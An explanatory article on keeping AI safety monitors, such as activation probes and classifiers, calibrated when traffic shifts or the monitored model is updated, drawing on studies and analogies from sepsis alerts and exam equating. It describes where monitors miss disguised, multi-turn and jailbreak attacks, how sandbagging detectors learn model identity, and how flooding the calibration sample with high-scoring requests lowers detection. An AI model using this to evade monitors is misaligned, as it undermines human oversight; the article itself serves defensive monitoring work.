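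Anthropic found a similar limit when it fine-tuned models to say whether they had lied. AUROC reached 0.95 on the kinds of lie in the training data but only about 0.70 to 0.75 on new kinds. Larger models that were only prompted, not fine-tuned for this, often did better.

A detector can also learn to separate the training examples by a feature unrelated to deception. In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues tested detectors for sandbagging (deliberately performing badly). Detection was 89% when the honest and deceptive texts came from a mixture of models, but 2% when both came from the same model, because the detectors had learned to recognise which model wrote the text.

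### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Long prompts affected the cyberattack probes that Kramár and colleagues built for Gemini more than any other shift did. One probe, which weights tokens by learned attention, flagged none of the long harmless prompts but missed 88% of long attacks. Training it on long prompts reduced the misses to 1.3% but raised false positives to 1.2%.

Length was not the only difficulty. The next table shows the share of attacks missed at cut-offs set on short prompts, with a prompted language model for comparison. The last column covers attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote to disguise them.

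| Monitor | Short attacks | Multi-turn attacks | Known jailbreaks | Disguised attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean score | 14% | 63% | 70% | 48% |
| Attention probe | 10% | 36% | 2% | 43% |
| Probe chosen for further tests | 9% | 26% | 2% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9% | 14% | 9% | 21% |

The chosen probe and Flash miss the same share of short attacks, but the probe misses twice as many disguised attacks as Flash. A test on short attacks alone would not show this difference. No monitor was best on every dataset, and a developer who knows only the average error can't tell how a monitor will perform when one kind of attack becomes more common.

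Work by Kramár and colleagues informed probes that Google now runs in Gemini products, but they report that their techniques do little against attackers who adapt to the monitor.

### Sepsis alerts during Covid-19

Hospitals had a sudden shift of this kind in 2020. The Epic Sepsis Model scores patients for signs of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted alerts at a fixed cut-off of 6, with at most one per patient per day. They compared the third week before each health system's first Covid-19 case with the third week after it.

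| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Patients with an alert, per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. But if only patients without alerts had left, the share of patients with alerts would have risen to 14% and the number of alerts would have stayed the same, so the additional 410 alerts a day must reflect a change in who was arriving or how ill they were. Nurses at the University of Michigan complained of too many alerts, and the hospital paused them in April.

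Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so some of the new alerts may have been correct. A correct alert can still be unhelpful if the hospital's response is designed for bacterial sepsis and the patient has Covid-19.

Slow changes in traffic can also increase errors. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* describes a sepsis model that researchers trained on patients from 2008 to 2010 and applied to patients from 2017 to 2019, with a 10% risk as the cut-off. Among 100 new patients, it would raise seven more false alarms than its earlier performance implied and miss one more of the 11 sepsis cases. Because both types of error increased, moving the cut-off could reduce one only by increasing the other further.

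### Noticing a shift without labels

A monitor's operator sees scores immediately, but may wait weeks to learn which conversations were harmful, or never find out. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, therefore used only the scores to detect shifts. The method measures the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the last 100 or 200 scores and a reference sample, known as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. It reports a shift when the gap exceeds a limit set using harmless traffic.

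In 87% of 800 tests, this method detected the shift and reported none on a matching stream without one. With a window of 100 scores, detection took about 40 prompts on average. But the streams switched abruptly from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones, which is a much larger change than most services will see. On more varied traffic, false reports of a shift became 5.4 times as frequent unless Leong reset the limit on representative data.

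The method is also bad at detecting increases in rare harm. In the invented service, a rise of 0.5 in harmless scores produces a gap of 0.20, which can be detected with about 50 conversations. A tenfold rise in attacks produces a gap of only 0.0008, and detecting it takes about three million conversations. Counting scores above 2.33 detects the same rise in attacks within a day, because the count grows by about 660, while chance alone would change it by only about 100.

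Even then, a higher count doesn't establish the cause, because the same 660 extra alarms would appear if there were no attacks and harmless scores rose by about 0.024.

### Resetting on recent harmless traffic

If harmless traffic has changed, the most direct remedy is to collect recent harmless conversations and set the cut-off again. The earlier sample-size rules still apply, so certifying a 1% limit takes at least 299 independent conversations each time. A longer collection period provides more data, but the data are older. If harmless scores rise by 0.01 a day, a cut-off based on the last 30 days is about 0.15 too low, and a nominal 1% false-positive rate is actually about 1.5%.

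The new sample also has to be harmless. When attacks are as rare as one in 10,000, an operator could treat all recent traffic as harmless with little effect on the cut-off. This fails when attacks are common or someone manipulates the sample. If the cut-off is set to flag the top 1% of traffic, an attacker who sent about 9,000 high-scoring requests a day could raise it from 2.33 to 3.09, which would reduce detection from 75% to 46%. Limiting how many conversations each account contributes to the sample makes this kind of manipulation harder.

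Another approach keeps the old labelled examples and gives more weight to those that resemble current traffic. This assumes covariate shift and requires an estimate of how much more common each kind of input has become. Leong made that estimate by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. For three of the four safety classifiers tested, that classifier separated old and new inputs perfectly, so every old example got the minimum weight and the reweighting had no effect. Compressing each input to 32 numbers helped on the one type of shift Leong rechecked.

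### Correcting for a changed base rate

If only the base rate has changed, the monitor needs no new training. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, correct its probabilities instead. Label shift leaves the likelihood ratio at each score alone, so with an old base rate π and a new one π′,

new odds = old odds × [π′/(1 − π′)] / [π/(1 − π)]

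When attacks in the invented service become ten times as common, the probability of harm at a score of 2.33 rises from 0.12% to 1.2%. The best cut-off under the lowest-cost rule therefore falls from 2.27 to 1.50.

The new base rate is usually unknown. Saerens and colleagues estimate it by repetition. They start from the old rate, correct every probability, take the average as the new rate, and continue until it settles. Lipton and colleagues use the alarms instead. The share of cases flagged, a, equals π′d + (1 − π′)f, which gives

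π′ = (a − f)/(d − f)

Suppose a pneumonia model was trained when 0.1% of patients had the disease, and in January it suddenly flags 5% of patients. If it catches 60% of cases and wrongly flags 0.04% of healthy patients, the estimated true rate is (5 − 0.04) / (60 − 0.04), or about 8.3%, well above the share flagged.

The method requires that sick and healthy patients produce the same kinds of X-ray as before, that the training data contained every class now present, and that the model flags the two groups at different rates. The last two conditions are easy to check for a monitor with two classes. The first is doubtful because attackers may also change their behavior as they become more numerous.

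The estimate is also unreliable when harm is rare. If 100 conversations in a day are harmful and the cut-off is 2.33, chance variation in the alarm count gives that day's estimate a standard error of about 135 conversations. If harmless scores drifted up by only 0.02, the estimate would rise to about 840. Counting scores above 3.72 instead reduces the standard error to about 46 and the effect of the drift to about 35 conversations. But the operator then has to measure a false-positive rate of 0.01% accurately, which takes tens of thousands of harmless examples.

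### A cut-off that adjusts itself

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, offer a method that assumes nothing about how the data change. They designed it for prediction ranges, but it carries over to a monitor. Let α be the target false-positive rate, and let αₜ be the share of calibration scores that the current cut-off leaves above it. After each harmless conversation, the monitor updates

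αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

where errₜ is 1 if the conversation raised a false alarm and 0 if it didn't. A false alarm lowers αₜ and so raises the cut-off. Each harmless conversation without an alarm lowers the cut-off slightly. The step size γ determines how fast this happens.

The long-run guarantee follows from simple bookkeeping. If αₜ falls below zero, the monitor raises no alarms until it recovers, and if αₜ exceeds 1, the monitor flags everything until it comes down. So αₜ can never move far outside the range from 0 to 1. Since every false alarm above the target rate pushes it down by a fixed amount, the total excess must also stay bounded. After T harmless conversations, the average false-positive rate differs from α by at most

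(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ)/(Tγ)

Gibbs and Candès used γ = 0.005 with a target error of 10%. For a monitor with a 1% target, the same step size guarantees an average false-alarm rate within 0.1 percentage points of the target after about 199,000 harmless conversations. But one false alarm cuts αₜ from 1% to about 0.5%, and three in quick succession switch the monitor off for nearly 100 harmless conversations. A smaller step avoids this problem, but *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) notes that it adapts slowly. Several later methods are designed to tune the step size automatically.

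The guarantee covers only the average over time, not detection, so a monitor could meet it by flagging far too much on some days and almost nothing on others.

Gibbs and Candès tested the method on stock-market volatility, where it stayed near its target through the 2008 financial crisis while a fixed version did not. The true volatility is known the next day, but a monitor can adjust its cut-off only after somebody has established that a conversation was harmless. If review takes a week, the adjustment is delayed by a week.

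### When a steady alarm rate hides misuse

An operator without labels might count every alarm as false and update the cut-off after every conversation. Counting alarms this way is nearly right while harm is rare, but the updates hold the alarm rate constant even when harmful conversations become more common. Suppose harmful conversations at the invented service increase from 100 to 10,000 a day. The cut-off rises from 2.33 to 2.67, and the service still gets about 10,000 alarms a day, but it now misses about 3,700 harmful conversations a day, up from 25.

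A fixed cut-off would have missed about 2,500 and produced 17,400 alarms, which somebody would probably have noticed. If a miss was still as bad as 1,000 false alarms, the cut-off should have fallen to 0.73 under the lowest-cost rule, but the automatic adjustment raised it.

Reviewing a random sample of alarms can reveal such a rise even when the number of alarms stays flat. Among 200 alarms, reviewers would find one or two harmful conversations before the increase and about 126 after it. If attacks had grown only tenfold, they would find about 15. At five minutes each, 200 reviews take about 17 hours. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) supplements a small number of human labels with many labels from a language model. In its tests on question answering, this method raised alarms sooner and kept false alarms below the 15%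 target.

Neither approach helps much with missed attacks. A random sample of 1,000 conversations without alarms has about a 2.5% chance of containing any of the 25 attacks that the invented service misses on an ordinary day. To check whether the detection rate has fallen, the operator has to send the monitor known attacks and keep adding new ones as attackers change their methods.

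## When the monitored model is updated

A cut-off can also stop working when the traffic stays the same but the developer updates the model. Probes are most at risk because they take the model's activations as input, and a new version computes different activations for the same prompt. A text classifier that scores only users' messages avoids this problem.

### Why a probe depends on its model

The developer fits a linear probe's weights, w, to one version of the model. If an update changes a prompt's activations from x to x + d, the score changes by w·d. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) points out that the probe responds only to movement along w, so even a large movement at right angles to w leaves the score unchanged.

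*Feature Drift*, by Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, describes one source of this movement. Fine-tuning (training an existing model further on a smaller dataset) mostly keeps the model's features but changes the contexts in which they are active or how strongly they activate.

An old cut-off can become inaccurate even when only a small part of the movement lies along w. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, fine-tuned Mistral-7B on several datasets. After 25 training steps on a safety dataset, harmless prompts had moved on average at an angle of about 88 degrees to w, almost a right angle. Yet the false-positive rate at the old cut-off was typically off by a factor of about ten across the model's layers. After the same amount of training on everyday instructions, it was off by a factor of about 1.6. This matched Shire and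 Kim's prediction that safety training would cause larger errors, but they trained only one model on each dataset.

### The same ranking with different error rates

Suppose an update changes every score in the invented service in the same way, harmful and harmless alike, and the cut-off stays at 2.33:

| Change to every score | AUROC | False-positive rate | False alarms per day | Detection rate |
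|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98 | 1% | 10,000 | 75% |
| Add 0.5 | 0.98 | 3.4% | 34,000 | 88% |
| Add 1 | 0.98 | 9.2% | 92,000 | 95% |
| Subtract 1 | 0.98 | 0.04% | 430 | 37% |
| Multiply by 1.25 | 0.98 | 3.1% | 31,000 | 87% |

AUROC stays the same because none of these changes alters the order of the scores. A developer who checked only AUROC after the update could not tell whether the service was producing 430 false alarms a day or 92,000.

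Tsatsos found a milder version of this in real models. He trained probes for harmful requests on four base models, which predict text but have not yet been trained to follow instructions, then applied the same probes to chat and reasoning models built from those base models. The direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but AUROC changed by at most 0.027 on the kind of prompts used to train the probes. On a second set of harmless prompts, written to sound dangerous, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the prompts on the base models and 38% to 68% on the reasoning models. These percentages are for the probes' default cut-off, which Tsatsos had not chosen to give a particular false-positive rate.

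### Sixteen updates with an unchanged cut-off

Shire and Kim measured how updating a model affects a cut-off set for a 1% false-positive rate. They trained probes to recognise harmful prompts and set each cut-off using harmless prompts kept out of training. Then they ran a third set of prompts through the old and new versions of the model, without changing the probe or the cut-off.

All 16 updates were public releases of open models with at most 9 billion parameters. The first phase covered seven updates, six of which turned a base model into one that follows instructions. Shire and Kim also tested two of these on a second dataset, making nine comparisons in that phase. The second phase covered the other nine updates, eight of which were to models that already followed instructions.

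In the first phase, the false-positive rate at least doubled in 8 of the 9 comparisons. In the second, it at least doubled in 2 of 9 and fell by more than half in one. The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%, which in the invented service would mean about 151,000 false alarms a day instead of 10,000. AUROC fell by only 0.0058 in that case, and it changed by no more than that in any other comparison.

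| Update | False-positive rate, new ÷ old | Detection rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to instruct | 17.4 | 40% to 79% | 0.917 to 0.911 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base to instruct | 6.8 | 41% to 68% | 0.920 to 0.921 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, both base | 3.2 | 42% to 57% | 0.916 to 0.916 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base to instruct | 1.6 | 37% to 43% | 0.909 to 0.913 |
| OLMo-2-7B, base to first fine-tuned version | 5.9 | 71% to 90% | 0.973 to 0.976 |
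| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 74% to 37% | 0.978 to 0.973 |
| Tulu-3-8B, last training step | 0.9 | 83% to 81% | 0.987 to 0.987 |

The ratios average over 1,000 random divisions of the harmless prompts, so the first is a little higher than 15.12/1.01.

A nearly constant shift in the scores would explain both Mistral results. If the scores follow bell curves whose spread didn't change, the base-to-instruct update raised harmless scores by about 1.3 standard deviations and harmful ones by about 1.1, and the update from v0.1 to v0.2 lowered both by about 1. An operator would soon notice the 15-fold increase in false alarms after the base-to-instruct update. The v0.2 update is more dangerous because the monitor would miss about 63% of harmful prompts instead of 26%, and the drop in alarms could look like an improvement.

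Shire and Kim recorded many of their predictions in their own code repository before they had the results, and they call these predictions registered. Their counts of doubled and halved rates are descriptive, because they chose those two limits after seeing the first scores. They also had no written rule for which updates went into the first phase. In 4 of the 10 comparisons where the rate at least doubled, a different division of the harmless prompts could have put the ratio just below 2.

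The difference between the phases is also hard to interpret. The models received plain text in the first phase, but nearly all of them received prompts in their chat format in the second, which could account for some of the difference. Small choices in the probe's design can also change the result. The update from Llama-3-8B-Instruct to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct more than doubled the false-positive rate when the probe used average activations, but at least halved it when Shire and Kim used the last token's activations and chose the layer again.

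Other checks support the main finding. Running an unchanged Mistral model on a different type of processor changed the false-positive rate by less than 0.3%. When a small neural network replaced the linear probe, the false-positive rate at least doubled in 7 of the 9 first-phase comparisons. With a looser target of 5%, the linear probe's rate at least doubled in 5 of the 18 comparisons and fell by more than half in one.

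### Predicting the change from the mean and spread

Shire and Kim then asked whether two numbers, the mean and the standard deviation of the harmless scores, are enough to explain the change. If the mean goes from μ₀ to μ₁ and the standard deviation from σ₀ to σ₁, their model replaces each old score s with

μ₁ + (s − μ₀) × σ₁/σ₀

and counts how many of the resulting scores reach the cut-off. For the second phase they registered their predictions before they had any of its test scores. Across 63 combinations of update and layer, the model's estimate of the change was within a factor of 1.5 of the real one in 90%. Using the mean alone, the figure was 73%.

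That 90% includes many cases where the false-positive rate hardly changed, which are easy to get right. Shire and Kim afterwards picked out the 22 cases where it did change. The model was within a factor of 1.5 in 77% of these, compared with 41% for the mean alone. The model also takes the new mean and spread from the same prompts whose false-positive rate it estimates, so it explains the change after the fact rather than forecasting it.

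The researchers turned the idea into a check that a developer can run after an update without labelling new data. The developer keeps the harmless prompts that set the cut-off, runs them through the updated model, and fits one bell curve to the old scores and another to the new ones. The check raises a warning if the share of the new curve above the cut-off is at least twice the old curve's share, or at most half of it.

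Suppose the scores of the invented service's stored harmless conversations had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 before an update, and have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1.2 after it. The share of scores above 2.33 rises from 1% to 6.4%, so the check raises a warning.

Shire and Kim tested the check on the first-phase updates with probes at many layers, 156 combinations in all, and measured the real false-positive rates on other harmless prompts. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov result confirmed a registered prediction, and the other results are descriptive:

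| Check | Damaged cases flagged | Undamaged cases cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in AUROC | 2% | 100% |
| Bell curves fitted to stored harmless scores | 92% | 90% |
| Counting stored prompts above the cut-off | 94% | 89% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test | 97% | 54% |

Counting the stored prompts that score above the cut-off works about as well as fitting curves and is easier to explain. It makes mistakes partly because only about ten of 1,000 stored prompts exceed a 1% cut-off, so chance typically changes the count by about three. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the whole distribution of scores, so it also reacts to changes that don't affect the share above the cut-off.

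### Earlier and parallel work on stale probes

The AUROC check in that comparison uses criteria from *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026), which considers only probes with an AUROC of at least 0.75 before the update. It counts a fall of at least 0.05 as a big drop and a probe that ends below 0.70 as unusable. None of Shire and Kim's 18 main comparisons would count as a failure by these criteria.

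Duan tested four kinds of probe on two open models with twelve updates, in 2,520 combinations of probe, layer and update. Quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely to make it cheaper to run, caused a big drop in probe performance in 1.9% of cases and made no probe unusable. Fine-tuning caused a big drop in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the method, and made 14% of probes unusable. Probes for personal information had a big drop in 57% of cases, compared with 8% for probes for requests that a model should refuse.

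These falls in AUROC are larger than those in Shire and Kim's fine-tuning tests. The median fall was about 0.009 in Shire and Kim's tests, compared with 0.037 for the same method in Duan's. The two studies used different models, data, tasks and amounts of training, and Shire and Kim could not determine which of these differences mattered.

Both studies nevertheless found that the new activations usually still contain the information a probe needs. Duan's new probes, trained on the updated models, recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. Shire and Kim's new probes did about as well as the old ones or slightly better. *The Base Case*, an anonymous paper that Shire and Kim describe, became public in October 2026 and reports a similar pattern. It follows probes with a 5% false-positive target across the training stages of two other open models, OLMo-3-7B and Apertus-8B. The probes' ranking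 of inputs held up, but their false-positive rate drifted, and updates to a base model changed the rate more than later updates did. This last result gives some independent support for the difference between Shire and Kim's two phases, although it doesn't rule out an effect of the prompt format in their data.

All three studies recommend checking probes again after the model's weights change, but they differ on what to check. To repair a probe, Duan prefers realignment, which uses unlabelled prompts to learn a map from the new activations back to the old ones so that the old probe still works. In all 111 cases that needed repair, realignment either recovered at least half of the lost AUROC or brought AUROC above 0.70.

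That standard doesn't involve a cut-off. Shire and Kim tested two kinds of realignment map in 27 comparisons, nine of which used their own fine-tunes. After realignment, the false-positive rate was still wrong by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 comparisons with one kind of map and in 13 with the other. They had preregistered a prediction of at least six failures in each group of nine. Four of the six groups had that many, and the other two had fewer. A developer who realigns a probe still has to measure the false-positive rate and may have to move the cut-off.

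### How testing bodies keep a pass mark's meaning

Exam boards have a similar problem each time they write a new edition of an exam, because the new questions may be harder. They solve it by equating, which converts scores on one edition to the scale of another. In *Principles and Practices of Test Score Equating*, Dorans, Moses and Eignor (2010) consider equating essential for any testing programme that keeps producing new editions and whose scores are meant to keep their meaning. They warn that one error in the conversion can affect every candidate's score.

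A new edition usually has new candidates too, so a lower average could mean harder questions or weaker candidates. To separate the two, a board can put the same questions, called anchor items, in both editions. Suppose that the pass mark on a 100-question exam was 64, and that both editions include the same 20 anchor items:

| | Last year | This year |
|---|---|---|
| Whole exam, mean (standard deviation) | 70 (10) | 64 (10) |
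| Anchor items, mean (standard deviation) | 14 (2.5) | 13 (2.5) |

von Davier (2003), in *Notes on Linear Equating Methods for the Non-Equivalent-Groups Design*, compares three ways to do the calculation. In the chain method, the board first converts the old pass mark to the anchor scale. A mark of 64 was 0.6 standard deviations below last year's average, which corresponds to 12.5 anchor items. The board then converts 12.5 anchor items to the new edition. It is 0.2 standard deviations below this year's anchor average, which corresponds to 62 marks.

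The new pass mark is therefore 62. The average fell by six marks, four because the candidates were weaker and two because the questions were harder. If the board kept the pass mark at 64, it would fail 50% of this year's candidates instead of 42%.

The *equate Package Vignette*, a guide to equating software, explains that the method assumes the anchor items account for all the difference in ability. If the items had leaked and this year's candidates averaged 14 on them, the same calculation would give a pass mark of 58. Benton's *Simultaneous linear equating for scenarios with optional test versions* describes how a board can give different candidates different sets of anchor items, possibly for security.

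### Equating a probe's scores

A developer has an easier task than an exam board. The same stored prompts can go through both versions of the model, so every prompt is an anchor item and there are no differences between groups to correct for. Linear equating then needs only the means and standard deviations of the stored harmless scores. For an old cut-off c,

new cut-off = μ₁ + (c − μ₀) × σ₁/σ₀

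This applies the formula from Shire and Kim's model to the cut-off instead of the scores. In the invented service, the update changed the mean from 0 to 0.5 and the standard deviation from 1 to 1.2, so the new cut-off is 0.5 + 2.33 × 1.2, or 3.30. It flags 1% of harmless conversations again, while the old cut-off would flag 6.4%.

Linear equating can fail if the distribution changes shape. In an example from the Center for Assessment's *A Matter of Indifference*, two editions of a test have almost the same average. Both editions give the same share of proficient students if the cut-off is 198, 199 or 201, but at 200 the shares differ by five percentage points. A monitor's cut-off is usually far into the tail, where a change in shape can matter a lot.

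Equipercentile equating avoids this by matching ranks. If 1% of the stored harmless prompts scored above the old cut-off on the old model, the developer picks the new cut-off so that 1% of them score above it on the new model. Shire and Kim tested this method with 1,000 stored prompts on the nine first-phase comparisons. They reported, as a descriptive result, that the average false-positive rate returned to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target.

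Those averages don't show the chance error in any single reset. With 1,000 prompts and a 1% target, the true false-positive rate after a reset typically differs from the target by about 32% of the target. If the scores follow a bell curve, setting the cut-off from their mean and standard deviation reduces the typical error to about 16%, because the cut-off then depends on all 1,000 scores instead of mainly the top ten. The sample-size rules for certifying a false-positive rate apply to a reset as they did to the original cut-off.

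*Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (Berlin, 2026), from Cisco, extends the idea to the whole scale. Its method converts scores so that 1% of harmless cases score 0.3 or higher, 0.1% score 0.5 or higher, and 0.01% score 0.7 or higher. The developer refits the conversion for each release to keep these rates the same, so customers can keep their old cut-offs.

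Berlin tested the scale on credit-card transactions that had not been used to fit it. The false-positive rate was within 2.3% of its target at the cut-offs for 10%, 1% and 0.1%, and within 7.2% at the cut-off for 0.01%. But the test used only one fraud detector, without retraining, so it is stronger evidence that the scale is accurate than that it stays stable from one release to the next.

The stored prompts also have to resemble the harmless traffic that the monitor will score. The same is true when a developer resets a cut-off because the traffic has changed. *The Base Case* reports that a reset restored the false-positive rate only when the prompts came from the population on which the developer had validated the cut-off. A reset can also fail if someone has tampered with the stored prompts or the update.

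Even within the right population, an update can affect some groups of prompts more than others. When Phi-3-mini became Phi-3.5-mini, the false-positive rate on Shire and Kim's main harmless prompts rose by 17%. On safe prompts with alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a computer process, the probe raised 2.2 times as many false alarms as before. A developer whose users often write such prompts should keep a separate stored set of them.

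### Why detection needs harmful examples

Matching harmless scores fixes the false-positive rate but says nothing about where the harmful scores have gone. In the invented service, the equated cut-off of 3.30 gives 1% false positives in every row of this table:

| Harmful scores after the update | AUROC | Detection at the old cut-off, 2.33 | Detection at the new cut-off, 3.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the same way as harmless ones (mean 4.1, spread 1.2) | 0.98 | 93% | 75% |
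| Rise by less (mean 3.5, spread 1.2) | 0.96 | 84% | 57% |
| Don't change (mean 3, spread 1) | 0.95 | 75% | 38% |

If the harmful scores don't change, detection at a 1% false-positive rate falls from 75% to 38%. AUROC falls by just under 0.04, too little to count as a big drop under Duan's criteria.

Specialists in equating call this problem a failure of population invariance. Dorans and Holland (2000), in *Population Invariance and the Equatability of Tests*, explain that the conversion between two tests should be the same for every group of candidates, but may differ between groups if the tests aren't truly equatable. Here, the groups are harmless and harmful prompts. One conversion works for both in the first row of the table, but not in the other rows. *Invariant Thinking vs. Invariant Measurement* quotes Dorans and Holland's warning that after an inappropriate conversion there is "rarely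 any indication in the data to alert us". Here, the stored harmless scores would look equally good in all three rows.

Real updates have caused such losses. After the Mistral base-to-instruct update, detection fell from 40% to 35% on one dataset and from 71% to 63% on the other, even though Shire and Kim had reset the cut-off. In the other seven comparisons, detection was close to its old level or higher. Duan measured detection at a 1% false-positive rate on each version of the model, so Duan's results show how much detection would remain after a perfect reset. For probes that detect harmful requests, the median AUROC fell by only 0.024, but median detection fell by 10 percentage points.

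To find such a loss, the developer has to run labelled harmful prompts through the new model as well. It can reuse the prompts from before the update, which need no new labels. With a hundred prompts, it would detect a fall from 75% to 38% but could easily miss a fall to 70%.

Probes that score a model's own answers need more work after an update. Stored transcripts contain the old model's words, and the updated model may lie less often or in a different way. For a deception probe, the developer would have to collect new answers from the updated model and determine which are deceptive.

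If the probe ranks harmful prompts less well than before, no cut-off can restore both error rates, so the developer needs a better probe. Training a new one on the updated model often works. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026), new probes for true and false statements made fewer errors on later versions of OLMo-3 than on the base model, whatever the number of labelled examples. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) instead builds probes on anchored coordinates, which describe each input by its similarity to a fixed set of reference inputs. These probes lost less performance after updates than standard probes, but occasionally failed when moved to a different model. Either kind of probe produces new scores, so the developer also has to set a new cut-off.
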